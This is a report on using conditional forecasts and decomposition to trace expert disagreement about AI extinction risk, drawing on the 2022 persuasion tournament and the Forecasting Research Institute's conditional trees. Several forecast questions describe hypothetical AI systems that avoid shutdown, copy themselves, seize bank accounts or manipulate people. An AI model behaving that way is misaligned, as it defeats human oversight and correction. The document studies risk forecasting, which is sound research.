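# Conditional forecasts as a test of whether disagreement about AI risk is empirical

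## Why ask for conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event, assuming another happens. Researchers collect these forecasts to find out what the dispute over AI risk is about. Some people who work on AI see a serious chance that systems more capable than humans will cause human extinction, because the systems pursue goals that conflict with human survival or because someone uses them to make a weapon. Others have heard the same arguments and put the chance this century far below 1%. Both sides can say how their estimates would change if a specified event happened, such as AI reaching a certain level of skill or causing a first serious accident. Their answers help show whether they expect different events or would draw different conclusions from the same ones.

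### The 2022 tournament

The clearest measurement of the disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, in one of the institute's posts on the results, the participants were 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The tournament asked about the year 2100, but most of the superforecasters earned that title from a company, Good Judgment Inc., on questions that close quickly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average question in one of that company's competitions stayed open for 214 days.

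The organizers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by each of three dates. They also asked about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar gives the median answers of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters in the institute's post on the AI forecasts.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
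|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is nearly 40 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. Small changes in such low estimates would change these ratios a lot, but the pattern is what we would expect if the two groups disagreed partly about timing.

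The participants had reasons to take one another seriously. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts in teams and writing out their reasoning, and the organizers paid prizes for rationales that helped others. The organizers could not reward accuracy about 2100 in 2022, so they used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and was scored on the accuracy of those predictions.

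Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, report that after four months neither side had materially moved the other. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of their existing views when the risk of an embarrassing score is decades away. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only at long range and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

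There are also more mundane explanations for why the gap persisted. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one participant doubted that comment threads were suited to the task, and another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament is only moderate evidence that argument can't close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the short-range record doesn't favor either group.

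### What such a gap could consist of

Even if both sides had understood each other perfectly, the gap between 3% and 0.38% could come from different expectations about events. The experts might think that AI will soon be able to improve itself, or that governments will fail to regulate it, while the superforecasters expect neither. Or the two groups could expect much the same events but interpret them differently. Both might foresee highly capable AI, which one group sees as the start of a catastrophe and the other as another powerful technology that people will learn to handle. The tournament offers some support for this second explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. For instance, their forecasts for when an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad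 were only five years apart, at 2030 and 2035. The institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as well, which would be surprising if they disagreed only about the future of AI.

Values may also explain the disagreement, although a probability isn't supposed to depend on what anyone wants. In an essay written in 1941 and included in *Facts and Values* (1963), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favors something that the other disfavors or favors less, and neither is content to leave it there. Stevenson's example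 is two men who plan to dine together and want different restaurants. The men can't both get what they want, but neither need be mistaken about anything, whereas at least one of the doctors must be.

Most serious arguments mix disagreement about facts with disagreement in attitude. Stevenson imagined a union that wants higher wages and a company that refuses. They will argue about facts, such as how far the cost of living has risen and how much the company earns. But their attitudes determine which facts are relevant. What the company paid fifty years ago is irrelevant because it would change nobody's mind about the raise. Attitudes also determine when the argument ends. If the company agrees to the raise, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even if that question is unsettled. If the two sides agreed on every fact but still wanted different things, neither would regard the dispute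 as over. Stevenson thought this was possible but would not guess how common it was. Temperament, early training or social position might keep two people in disagreement even if both knew the complete scientific truth.

He warns in his essay that an argument can be about attitudes and still be a disagreement in belief, as when two people dispute whether most voters will favor a new tax. A dispute over whether governments will come to take AI risk seriously is of the same kind, because it concerns what other people will want, and events can settle it.

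The tournament shows that people can disagree in belief and still agree in attitude. Its organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce various existential risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share, although one group thought extinction from AI eight times as likely as the other did. They differed on a third question, about dividing $50 billion in a world that so far spent nothing on such risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. The reverse can also happen. In an example of Stevenson's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes, a boy agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway. Two people could likewise agree that the risk from AI is 1% and disagree about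 whether it is worth taking.

Stevenson imagined the facts settled and considered whether the dispute would remain. Conditional forecasts apply this method one step earlier, within disagreement in belief. They show whether forecasters who suppose that one near-term event is settled still disagree about the distant one.

### Conditional probability and the test

Probability here means degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certain the event won't happen) to 1 (certain it will). There are no comparable past cases from which to calculate how often AI causes extinction, so a figure of 3% can only express how strongly someone expects it, given what they know.

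Call the distant question in dispute the outcome question, U, and call a specified, checkable event that might change someone's mind about it a condition, C. The conditional probability P(U|C), read "the probability of U given C", is P(U and C) divided by P(C). Of all the futures in which C happens, weighted by how likely they are, it is the share in which U happens too. Now, U must come about either along with C or without it. Adding the two routes together gives the rule of total probability:

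P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not-C) × P(U|not-C)

Two colleagues, Ruth and Sam, disagree about how likely their train is to make them late for a morning meeting (U). Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance of snow overnight (C). She gives a 60% chance of being late if it snows and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so her overall figure is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. Sam agrees with Ruth's estimates for both cases but thinks snow is only 10% likely, so Sam's overall figure is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15%. Their overall figures differ by 30 points only because they disagree about the chance of snow.

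A third colleague, Olga, also says 15%. She agrees with Ruth that snow is 70% likely, but thinks the railway can handle it, so her chance of being late is 15% whether or not it snows. Sam and Olga give the same answer to the outcome question for different reasons, and Ruth can't tell from that answer which of them to show the weather forecast to.

In the simplest form of the test, two sides that differ only over whether C will happen should agree about U when both suppose that C happens, and also when both suppose that it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example about AI. If people disagree about how soon AI will be able to write code to improve itself, but agree that this would put humanity in serious danger, their estimates of the danger should match when they all suppose that AI does improve itself.

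Algebra shows how demanding this is. When two people share both conditional probabilities, the gap between their overall figures equals the gap between their probabilities for C, multiplied by the difference C makes to U. For Ruth and Sam, that is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percentage points. The tournament medians, if we treat each as one person's view, are 2.62 points apart. If a single condition explained that whole gap, and the two sides were 30 points apart on its probability, both would have to believe that it raises the risk of extinction by almost 9 points. To keep their total at 0.38%, the superforecasters could then give the condition no more than about a 4% chance, while the experts would have to consider it quite possible.

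The organizers did collect a few conditional answers in a survey after the tournament, which asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor entirely) had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median expert gave 6%. The same respondents' unconditional medians had been 0.225% and 2%. Both groups gave higher estimates on the assumption that such AI arrives, so its arrival matters to both. The ratio between their estimates fell from about ninefold to sixfold, but the gap grew from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points. If these figures are even roughly right, different expectations about when general AI will arrive can't be the main source of the two groups' disagreement. The figures are rough, since only 23 experts answered and the survey did not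 define extinction as the tournament had. The survey also did not ask for the risk if general AI fails to arrive.

### Where the method came from

The idea of using conditional forecasts this way predates the tournament by a few months. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) raised the problem that questions that resolve within a year or two let forecasters learn how well they are doing but may have little to do with extinction, while the questions that plainly matter take decades to resolve. The paper proposed linking the two in a conditional tree, a branching diagram of dated conditions that lead to the outcome question, with a probability on each branch. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments first identified superforecasters, is now the institute's chief scientist, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank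 of Chicago, is its research director.

They also proposed the Evidence Ratio, a measure of how useful a condition is. It is the difference between forecasters' average estimate of U if the condition happens and their average if it doesn't, divided by how widely their estimates vary within each branch. Whether the Red Sox win the World Series scores about zero, because nobody's view of AI depends on it. A condition scores well when it makes a large difference to the estimates and when the estimates of people who disagreed beforehand converge once they suppose it. The ratio was meant to evaluate questions, but it can also be used to analyze a disagreement, since a condition that makes forecasters' estimates converge identifies something they disagreed about.

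The institute has since turned the proposal into a procedure, which *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes and applies to AI risk. The researchers first fix the outcome question, with a date and a definition strict enough that everyone is forecasting the same thing. They then ask people who know the subject which earlier events would substantially change their estimates, and rewrite those events as checkable questions. Next they ask forecasters how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome would be if the event happened and if it did not. Finally they rank the events by value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the outcome from finding out whether the event happened. To test a disagreement, they need these answers from both sides. In 2023 the institute put such questions to 22 people it chose because they disagreed.

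## What agreement and disagreement on conditionals show

Ruth and Sam's disagreement about the train was easy to trace because they gave the same two conditional forecasts. Most pairs of forecasters disagree both about whether a condition will happen and about what would follow if it did. We can still work out how much of the gap between their overall estimates comes from each disagreement.

### Splitting the gap

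Take two people, A and B, who have each given three probabilities: P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not-C). Let d stand for the difference C makes to a person's estimate, P(U|C) − P(U|not-C). The rule of total probability then becomes

P(U) = P(U|not-C) + P(C) × d

Subtracting A's version from B's gives the gap. The awkward term is P(C) × d, because A and B may differ on both factors. But the difference between two such products equals the difference in each factor times the average of the other factor, added together. Substituting that and collecting terms leaves two parts:

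Forecast part = [B's P(C) − A's P(C)] × average d

Conditional part = average P(C) × [B's P(U|C) − A's P(U|C)] + average P(not-C) × [B's P(U|not-C) − A's P(U|not-C)]

The conditional part is the gap that would remain if both people adopted the average of their two forecasts of C. The forecast part is the rest of the gap.

Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition, after Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out her formula and its history. She wanted to know, for instance, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from one population being older, and how much from people of the same age dying at different rates. This report adapts the formula to a pair of forecasters, replacing age groups with the two branches, C and not-C, and death rates with P(U) on each branch. The Forecasting Research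 Institute uses a different measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know whether C happened.

The table gives the answers of two invented pairs of people. Rosenberg and colleagues made up Alice and Bob to illustrate a good condition, which is whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030. The condition for the second pair, Nadia and Tom, is whether an AI accident will kill at least a hundred people by 2030. For both pairs, U is human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

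| | Alice | Bob | Tom | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of C | 1% | 44% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of U if C happens | 90% | 90% | 0.3% | 22% |
| Chance of U if C doesn't happen | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 19% |
| Overall chance of U | 1.0% | 40.0% | 0.16% | 19.9% |

Bob's forecast of fast growth is 43 points higher than Alice's, and such growth raises their estimates by an average of 89.6 points. Their different growth forecasts therefore account for 38.5 points of the 39-point gap between their estimates, or about 99%. The other half a point comes from their slight disagreement about a world without such growth. By the end of 2030, they should both say 90% if fast growth has happened and be 0.6 points apart if it hasn't.

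Nadia and Tom agree about how likely the accident is, so the forecast part of their gap is zero and all 19.7 points come from their conditionals. They will be 21.7 points apart if the accident happens and 18.9 points apart if it doesn't, so either way they will disagree about as much as they do now. Two people who agree about C and disagree about U must disagree about at least one of the conditionals. Their other answers also limit the conditionals they can give. P(C) × P(U|C) can't be larger than P(U), so someone who puts the overall risk at 0.16% and the chance of an accident at 30% can't put the risk after an accident much above 0.5%.

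### Patterns of answers

Real answers are rarely as clear-cut as Alice and Bob's. In the 2023 study, the researchers expected members of the concerned group to put the risk above 10%, while members of the skeptical group had earlier put it below 1%. The outcome question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of population or economy. The results use aliases for the participants.

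| Pattern | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditionals, different forecasts of C | Alice and Bob on economic growth | They disagree about whether C will happen, and finding out should nearly end the dispute |
| Same direction, different size | Blake and Yael on dangerous abilities | Both treat C as evidence about U, but most of their gap has another source |
| Opposite directions | Participants on very fast growth | They interpret the same event in contrary ways, and finding out may drive them apart |
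| Only one person moves | Riley and Claire on alignment researchers | C matters to one person's reasoning and not to the other's |
| Neither moves | The two groups' medians on required testing | C is irrelevant to this dispute, even if they disagree about C itself |

Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, considered whether testers would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake thought this 15% likely and would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.22% if testers reached that conclusion and 0.196% if they didn't. Yael thought it 31.5% likely and would put the risk at 30.5% if they did and 19.4% if they didn't. Both would see such a finding as bad news, but their disagreement about how likely it is accounts for only 0.9 points, or 4%, of the 22.7-point gap between their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

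That figure depends on averaging two very different values of d. Using only Blake's would make the forecast part almost zero, and using only Yael's would make it 1.8 points, or 8% of the gap. Kitagawa also published a three-part version that reports the ambiguous portion separately. For Blake and Yael, the choice of version hardly matters, because more than 90% of the gap comes from the conditionals in every version.

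The researchers asked participants how their estimate of the risk would change if world economic output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would raise it, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Both the concerned group and the skeptics included people who would raise it and people who would lower it. Xander, a concerned participant, would lower the estimate to about 25%, because humanity would have survived a year with AI powerful enough to produce such growth. Hank, a skeptic, thought that a world relying on the same AI-created technology might be more vulnerable to disruption.

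The split can mislead in such cases. Suppose two people both think C is 50% likely and both put the overall risk at 20%. One would say 30% if C happened and 10% if it didn't, and the other would say the reverse. They have no gap today, and both parts of the split are zero. But once they learn whether C happened, they will be 20 points apart. So anyone who uses the split also needs to look at the conditionals.

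Riley and Claire considered whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley, who is in the concerned group, would go from a risk estimate of 30% to 15% if this happened and to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley also thought this reassuring outcome more likely, at 20% compared with Claire's 1%, so the forecast part is about −1.8 points. If both adopted the average of their two forecasts, the gap between their risk estimates would widen from 30 points to almost 32. We can't tell from Claire's answer whether she had a good reason to ignore these researchers or would ignore any evidence.

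The researchers found six conditions that would not change the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. One was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release. The concerned group's median forecast for this was 80% and the skeptics' was 10%, one of the largest differences in the study. But with or without the requirement, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 21% and the skeptics' was 0.1%. People can disagree strongly about AI policy without this adding to their disagreement about catastrophe.

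A condition may also fail to change people's forecasts because of how the researchers worded it. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Yet neither group's median forecast moved on a question about whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this. One concerned participant said such demonstrations would not be very hard to produce.

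### Disagreement about conditionals is still about facts

Nadia and Tom's dispute is empirical, even though none of the gap between them lies in their forecasts of the accident. They disagree about what would happen in the decades after an accident, which the accident itself can't settle. A conditional probability is as much a belief about the world as any other probability, so theirs is a disagreement in belief, in Stevenson's sense.

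The difference might come from their forecasts of something later. Suppose we ask them about a second condition, D, which is that AI systems run most of the world's industry without human supervision by 2060. Assuming the accident has happened, Nadia thinks D is 50% likely and Tom thinks it is 0.5% likely. They agree that the risk of extinction is 40% if both the accident and D happen. If only the accident happens, Nadia puts the risk at 4% and Tom puts it at 0.1%. These answers are consistent with the 22% and 0.3% they gave before. When we split the 21.7-point gap between those two figures, 18.8 points (87%) come from their different forecasts of D. So their apparent disagreement about how to interpret an accident is mostly a disagreement about how much control people will give to AI.

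Sometimes the further condition is hidden in the wording of the original one. Rosenberg and colleagues, who credit the idea to Alex Lawsen, give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system that holds out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine an incident that only technically counts. James, a skeptic, raised this problem with the question about dangerous abilities, saying the abilities might be present in a "Yes, but only barely" form. Two people who picture different versions of C will give different conditional forecasts even if they would agree about each version. To check for this, we can describe the alarming version separately and ask how likely it is, given that C happens.

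The same difficulty affects the published analysis most similar to this split. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for economic forecasts under each scenario. They then divided the variation in expert opinion between beliefs about AI progress and beliefs about its economic effects. They described the scenarios in detail, but their method must still assume that respondents understood them in much the same way.

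There is no obvious place to stop adding conditions. If Nadia and Tom still disagreed about the risk after supposing D, a third condition might explain why, and then a fourth. Each new condition can turn some of the disagreement about conditionals into disagreement about forecasts. If we described everything up to 2100, they would have to agree, because the description would include whether humanity was extinct. So a dispute that persists after supposing any one event may still be factual. That event doesn't account for the dispute, and we may need to look at later or different events. In the 2023 study, for example, the groups' median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450. No condition that resolves by 2030 could account for much of that difference.

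The split also shows where a gap lies but not what caused it. Bob might expect fast growth because he has studied the economics of automation, or because he tends to expect dramatic change of every kind. The forecast part would be 99% in both cases. If the cause were his general tendency, he and Alice would probably disagree about many other conditions too, and settling this one would resolve only one of those disagreements.

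### Conditions too close to the outcome

It is easy to get people to agree on conditionals by choosing a bad condition. In the extreme case, C is the same as U, so everyone gives P(U|C) as 100% and P(U|not-C) as 0%, and the forecast part accounts for the whole gap. Nadia and Tom would pass the test, but they would have agreed only on a tautology. We would learn little more by using "AI will have killed 90% of humanity by 2099" as the condition.

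*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) recommends banning any condition whose criteria overlap with those of the outcome question (U), such as "U happens and so does something else". A condition with entirely separate criteria can still be observed too late to be useful, so it should also be observable well before the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with climate change. If the outcome question is whether more than two billion people will die or be displaced by 2100, the average global temperature in 2040 is useful to ask about, because we will know it sixty years earlier and it will remove some of the uncertainty. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock recommending questions that give "early, forecastable indications of which envisioned future is likely to emerge".

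You can't tell from the forecasts alone whether a condition is trivial. Alice and Bob's 90% and their figures below 1% would look much the same if their condition nearly amounted to extinction. Their agreement is informative because economists measure growth separately from deaths, and because the question resolves seventy years before 2100. Nadia and Tom's agreement about D is less informative because D comes thirty years later, and because some people would say that a world whose industry runs without human supervision is already halfway to catastrophe.

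Moving the condition earlier has a drawback, though. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that their conditions explained little partly because so much can happen between 2030 and 2100. An early condition may therefore not change people's forecasts even when their dispute is entirely about future events, while a late one may produce uninformative agreement. Asking about several conditions at different dates avoids relying on either.

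### Several conditions at once

The split works for a conditional tree of any size if we replace the two branches with all the paths through the tree, where a path is one complete combination of answers. To get the forecast part, we take the difference between the two people's probabilities for each path, multiply it by their average P(U) on that path, and sum over all the paths. To get the conditional part, we multiply the difference between their P(U) on each path by their average probability for that path, and sum again.

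Nadia and Tom's two conditions give four paths. The table fills in their answers for the case without an accident, again with invented numbers.

| Path | Nadia's chance of path | Tom's chance of path | Nadia's risk on path | Tom's risk on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident and unsupervised industry | 15% | 0.15% | 40% | 40% |
| Accident only | 15% | 29.85% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Unsupervised industry only | 35% | 0.14% | 34% | 34% |
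| Neither | 35% | 69.86% | 4% | 0.03% |

Nadia and Tom have not changed their minds about anything, and their overall estimates are still 19.9% and 0.16%. But asking them a second question has raised the forecast part from zero, with the accident alone, to 16.8 points, or 85% of the gap.

Each branch's contribution to the forecast part has no meaning on its own, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of which outcome to count. In *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups*, Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024) give a similar warning about populations, that only the total effect of composition can be interpreted. For Alice and Bob, if we count extinction, the fast-growth branch contributes 38.7 points to the forecast part and the other branch takes away 0.2, for a total of 38.5. If we count survival, the fast-growth branch contributes 4.3 points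 and the other takes away 42.8, so the total is the same size but negative.

We also can't test conditions one at a time and add up the results, because the conditions may overlap. If we asked Alice and Bob about economic growth twice, in slightly different words, each version would account for 99% of their gap and the sum would be 198%. A similar error could occur with the 2023 results, which include the question about dangerous AI abilities under two names, once as a ten-minute forecast and once as an hour-long one. By the institute's measure, each version should remove between 5% and 6% of the disagreement for the median pair, but adding the two would count the same event twice. Adding results for different conditions that tend to occur together causes a milder form of the same error.

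Adding can also give too small a total. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires both a very capable system and a system with hostile goals, and has a 90% chance of happening if both exist. Two forecasters put the chance of each condition at 10%. One thinks the conditions are unrelated, and so puts the chance of both at 1% and the overall risk at 0.9%. The other thinks very capable systems usually develop hostile goals, and puts the chance of both at 8% and the overall risk at 7.2%. Neither condition accounts for any of the gap when tested alone, because the forecasters agree on how likely each one is. In a tree, the whole gap comes from their forecasts of hostile goals given a very capable system.

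Even with a complete tree, each condition's share can depend on which condition we consider first. *The groupwise decomposition* (Paglino, 2026) addresses a similar problem in explaining why life expectancy differs between a whole population and one part of it, where each group's contribution depends on which other groups are already in the calculation. Averaging over the possible orders, with suitable weights, gives contributions that add up to the total. Forecasters could do the same with conditions, but only if they had given probabilities for combinations of them.

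Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for those, so we can't tell from their results whether a dozen conditions together would explain much more than the best one. They could hardly have asked for all of them, because each extra condition doubles the number of paths, and a full tree for the study's 33 quick questions would have more than eight billion. Anyone building a tree must pick a few conditions, and two people may choose different ones. Molly points out that one person may regard two questions as practically the same while another considers both essential. She suggests that each person build a tree and then make forecasts on the other's, so they can see whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which questions belong in the tree.

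## Finding the conditions with conditional trees

To find conditions worth forecasting, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people individually about what would change their minds. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, they talked to 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most informative questions. Their report includes the interview guide and notes on what went wrong, so others can repeat the procedure.

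### The interview

An interview lasts about an hour and begins with the outcome question, which in this study was whether the human population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewer presses for a single probability that takes everything into account, and doesn't accept an answer like "very likely if we do nothing" because it is a conditional forecast. The interviewee then talks for a few minutes about the main forces that will raise or lower the risk.

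Next, the interviewer asks what could happen by 2030 that would raise the interviewee's estimate the most. The interviewee must think the event is at least 10% likely. After five or ten minutes of ideas, the interviewer reads the list back, and the interviewee picks the best one or joins several with "and" or "or". The interviewee says how likely the event is and what the risk of extinction would be if it happened. The interviewer adds the event to a diagram they can both see. They repeat the process for 2050 and 2070, looking for stronger and stronger signs of danger along a single branch.

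One expert's branch started with AI systems locking many people out of some important part of life by 2030. By 2050, AI systems would be causing large-scale deaths while governments failed to respond adequately. By 2070, there would still be no general AI that reliably pursued the goals its developers intended. Across all the interviews, assuming an event would happen multiplied the interviewee's starting estimate by about 1.9 on average.

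The interviews ran into several problems. The default dates didn't suit people who expected very capable AI within a few years, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own. When someone's estimate was already very high, the interviewers asked for events that would lower it. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic events that were unlikely to happen. A few, mostly older professors, wouldn't keep to the format, and the researchers struggled to turn their ideas into questions. The researchers also regret not asking how likely each event was, a step they have since added to the script. Without those probabilities, we can't tell how much the interviewees expected to learn from the events they named.

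### From an idea to a checkable question

A team of eight wrote the final questions, because few interviewees had experience writing questions and doing so would have used up the interview hour. The team drafted several versions of each question and looked for ways each version could go wrong, such as a "yes" answer when the thing the expert feared had not really happened. They also considered how easily someone could settle the question and how much a forecaster would have to read. If an event seemed almost certain or almost impossible, they changed the thresholds, because the answer would teach forecasters little. The 24 interviews produced 75 questions.

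Two of these questions are about warning shots, which are harmful or alarming AI events that fall short of catastrophe but could be evidence of worse to come. One is about the lockout from the branch above, which the researchers call "administrative disempowerment". The answer is yes if at least one of five things happens in some country by 2030. For example, AI systems might keep at least 1% of the population from much of their money for a year, or stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. For scale, the researchers told forecasters that about 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony conviction.

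The other warning shot, "power-seeking behavior", came from a different expert, who had suggested only that conflicts with an AI system might force people to shut it down. In the final version, the answer is yes if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it seeks power in any of seven ways. These include taking control of a bank account, manipulating people into acting for it, and spreading copies of itself. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop.

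Making a question checkable can change its meaning. The expert who proposed the lockout had specified that society's response would be inadequate, but the final question leaves this out, so each forecaster has to guess how governments would react. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why experts thought a warning shot would make extinction more likely, when it might frighten governments into acting. The expert's original wording had settled that question. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect this type of event to provoke a useful response. It added that the concerned group in the 2023 study would lower its estimate after warning shots that killed many people or did great damage.

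### How informative the questions were

Answering all 75 questions at 20 minutes each would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. So the researchers first asked eight superforecasters for snap judgments, about a minute per question. They used these judgments, along with ratings from colleagues standing in for the experts, to pick 11 questions for a full survey. They added two more in a later survey.

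They scored each question by value of information, as a percentage of the most that the forecaster could learn. A question would score 100% if its answer settled the outcome question completely, and zero if it made no difference. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, such as whether an AI will be able to make a high-quality film on request in 2028.

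Nine of the 13 tree questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by about 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). The later tree questions were eleven times as informative in this sample, but that difference was not significant (p = .10). The comparison is a weak test because the people who wrote the platform questions weren't trying to find signs of extinction. The scores were also low in absolute terms, with the tree questions for 2030 averaging only 1.2%.

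A single answer could also have a large effect. The lockout question had the highest average score of the 2030 questions, 3.55%, mostly because of one superforecaster. This person gave the lockout a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of the risk they saw was in futures with a lockout. That answer scored 25%. Without it, the question's average would drop to about 0.5%, and the interview questions' advantage for 2030 would shrink from nine times to about six. Two months earlier, the same person's snap judgment on the same question had scored 1.8%.

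The snap judgments were a poor filter for the 2030 questions, because their scores had almost no correlation with those from the full survey (0.03). One question was about whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would double every two years. It scored zero on every respondent's answers in the quick round but came second among the 2030 questions in the full survey. The researchers had also included two randomly chosen low-scoring questions as a check, and the experts ranked one of them second for 2030. Some of the 62 questions that never reached the full survey may have been better than the ones that did.

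### Two warning shots in numbers

Eleven experts took a shorter version of the survey, each answering three or six randomly selected questions. On average, they put the risk of extinction at 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The table gives each group's average probability for three of the conditions, and the average factor by which its members would multiply their estimate of the risk if the condition came true.

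| Condition | Experts' probability | Effect on experts' risk | Superforecasters' probability | Effect on superforecasters' risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or work by 2030 | 37% | × 1.9 | 16% | × 13.4 |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 54% | × 1.4 | 38% | × 2.4 |
| No aligned general AI exists by 2070 | 46% | × 1.5 | 34% | × 0.8 |

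A lockout would raise the experts' average estimate of the risk from 17% to about 32%. A power-seeking system would raise it to about 24%, and if no such system appeared by 2050, it would fall to about 10%. We can't multiply the two increases to get the risk after both events, because the events may provide some of the same evidence and the researchers never asked the experts about the combination.

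The superforecasters' averages are inconsistent even for a single branch. Taken at face value, they mean that a lockout has a 16% chance of happening and would multiply the risk by 13.4. Futures with a lockout would then contain more than twice as much risk as all futures combined, which is impossible. One superforecaster would raise their estimate a hundredfold after a lockout but thought one very unlikely. The other seven thought a lockout much more likely, at 18% on average, but would leave their estimates about the same. Averaging the probabilities and the multipliers separately combines the first person's large increase with the others' higher probabilities.

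To build a true tree, the researchers went back to the superforecasters with four high-scoring conditions. Two were the lockout and the power-seeking system. The others were that experts would judge extinction-level pathogens to be feasible and fairly cheap, and that AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people without an effective response. Seven superforecasters estimated how likely each of the sixteen combinations of answers was, and the risk of extinction if it came about. As they worked, a spreadsheet showed them the overall risk their answers implied. The researchers then averaged the answers for each combination.

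The combined tree uses questions from the interviews, selected by their ratings, and probabilities from a new round of forecasts, rather than joining the individual interview trees together. The tree starts from a risk of 0.94%. If all four conditions come true, the risk rises to about 10%, and if none do, it falls to about 0.3%. If the pathogens and deaths conditions both come true, whether or not the other two do, it rises to 6.2%. The superforecasters gave that pair of events a 2.8% chance.

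The starting figure is higher than the earlier 0.25% partly because two people had raised their estimates since the main survey, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that recent events or the exercise of working through the combinations might explain the increases. One person's estimate changed by more than most of the conditions would have changed it.

### Choosing a condition

A condition should have a clear answer well before the outcome is known. It should also have a real chance of going either way, and the answer should matter to at least one side. These requirements conflict, so anyone choosing conditions has to compromise.

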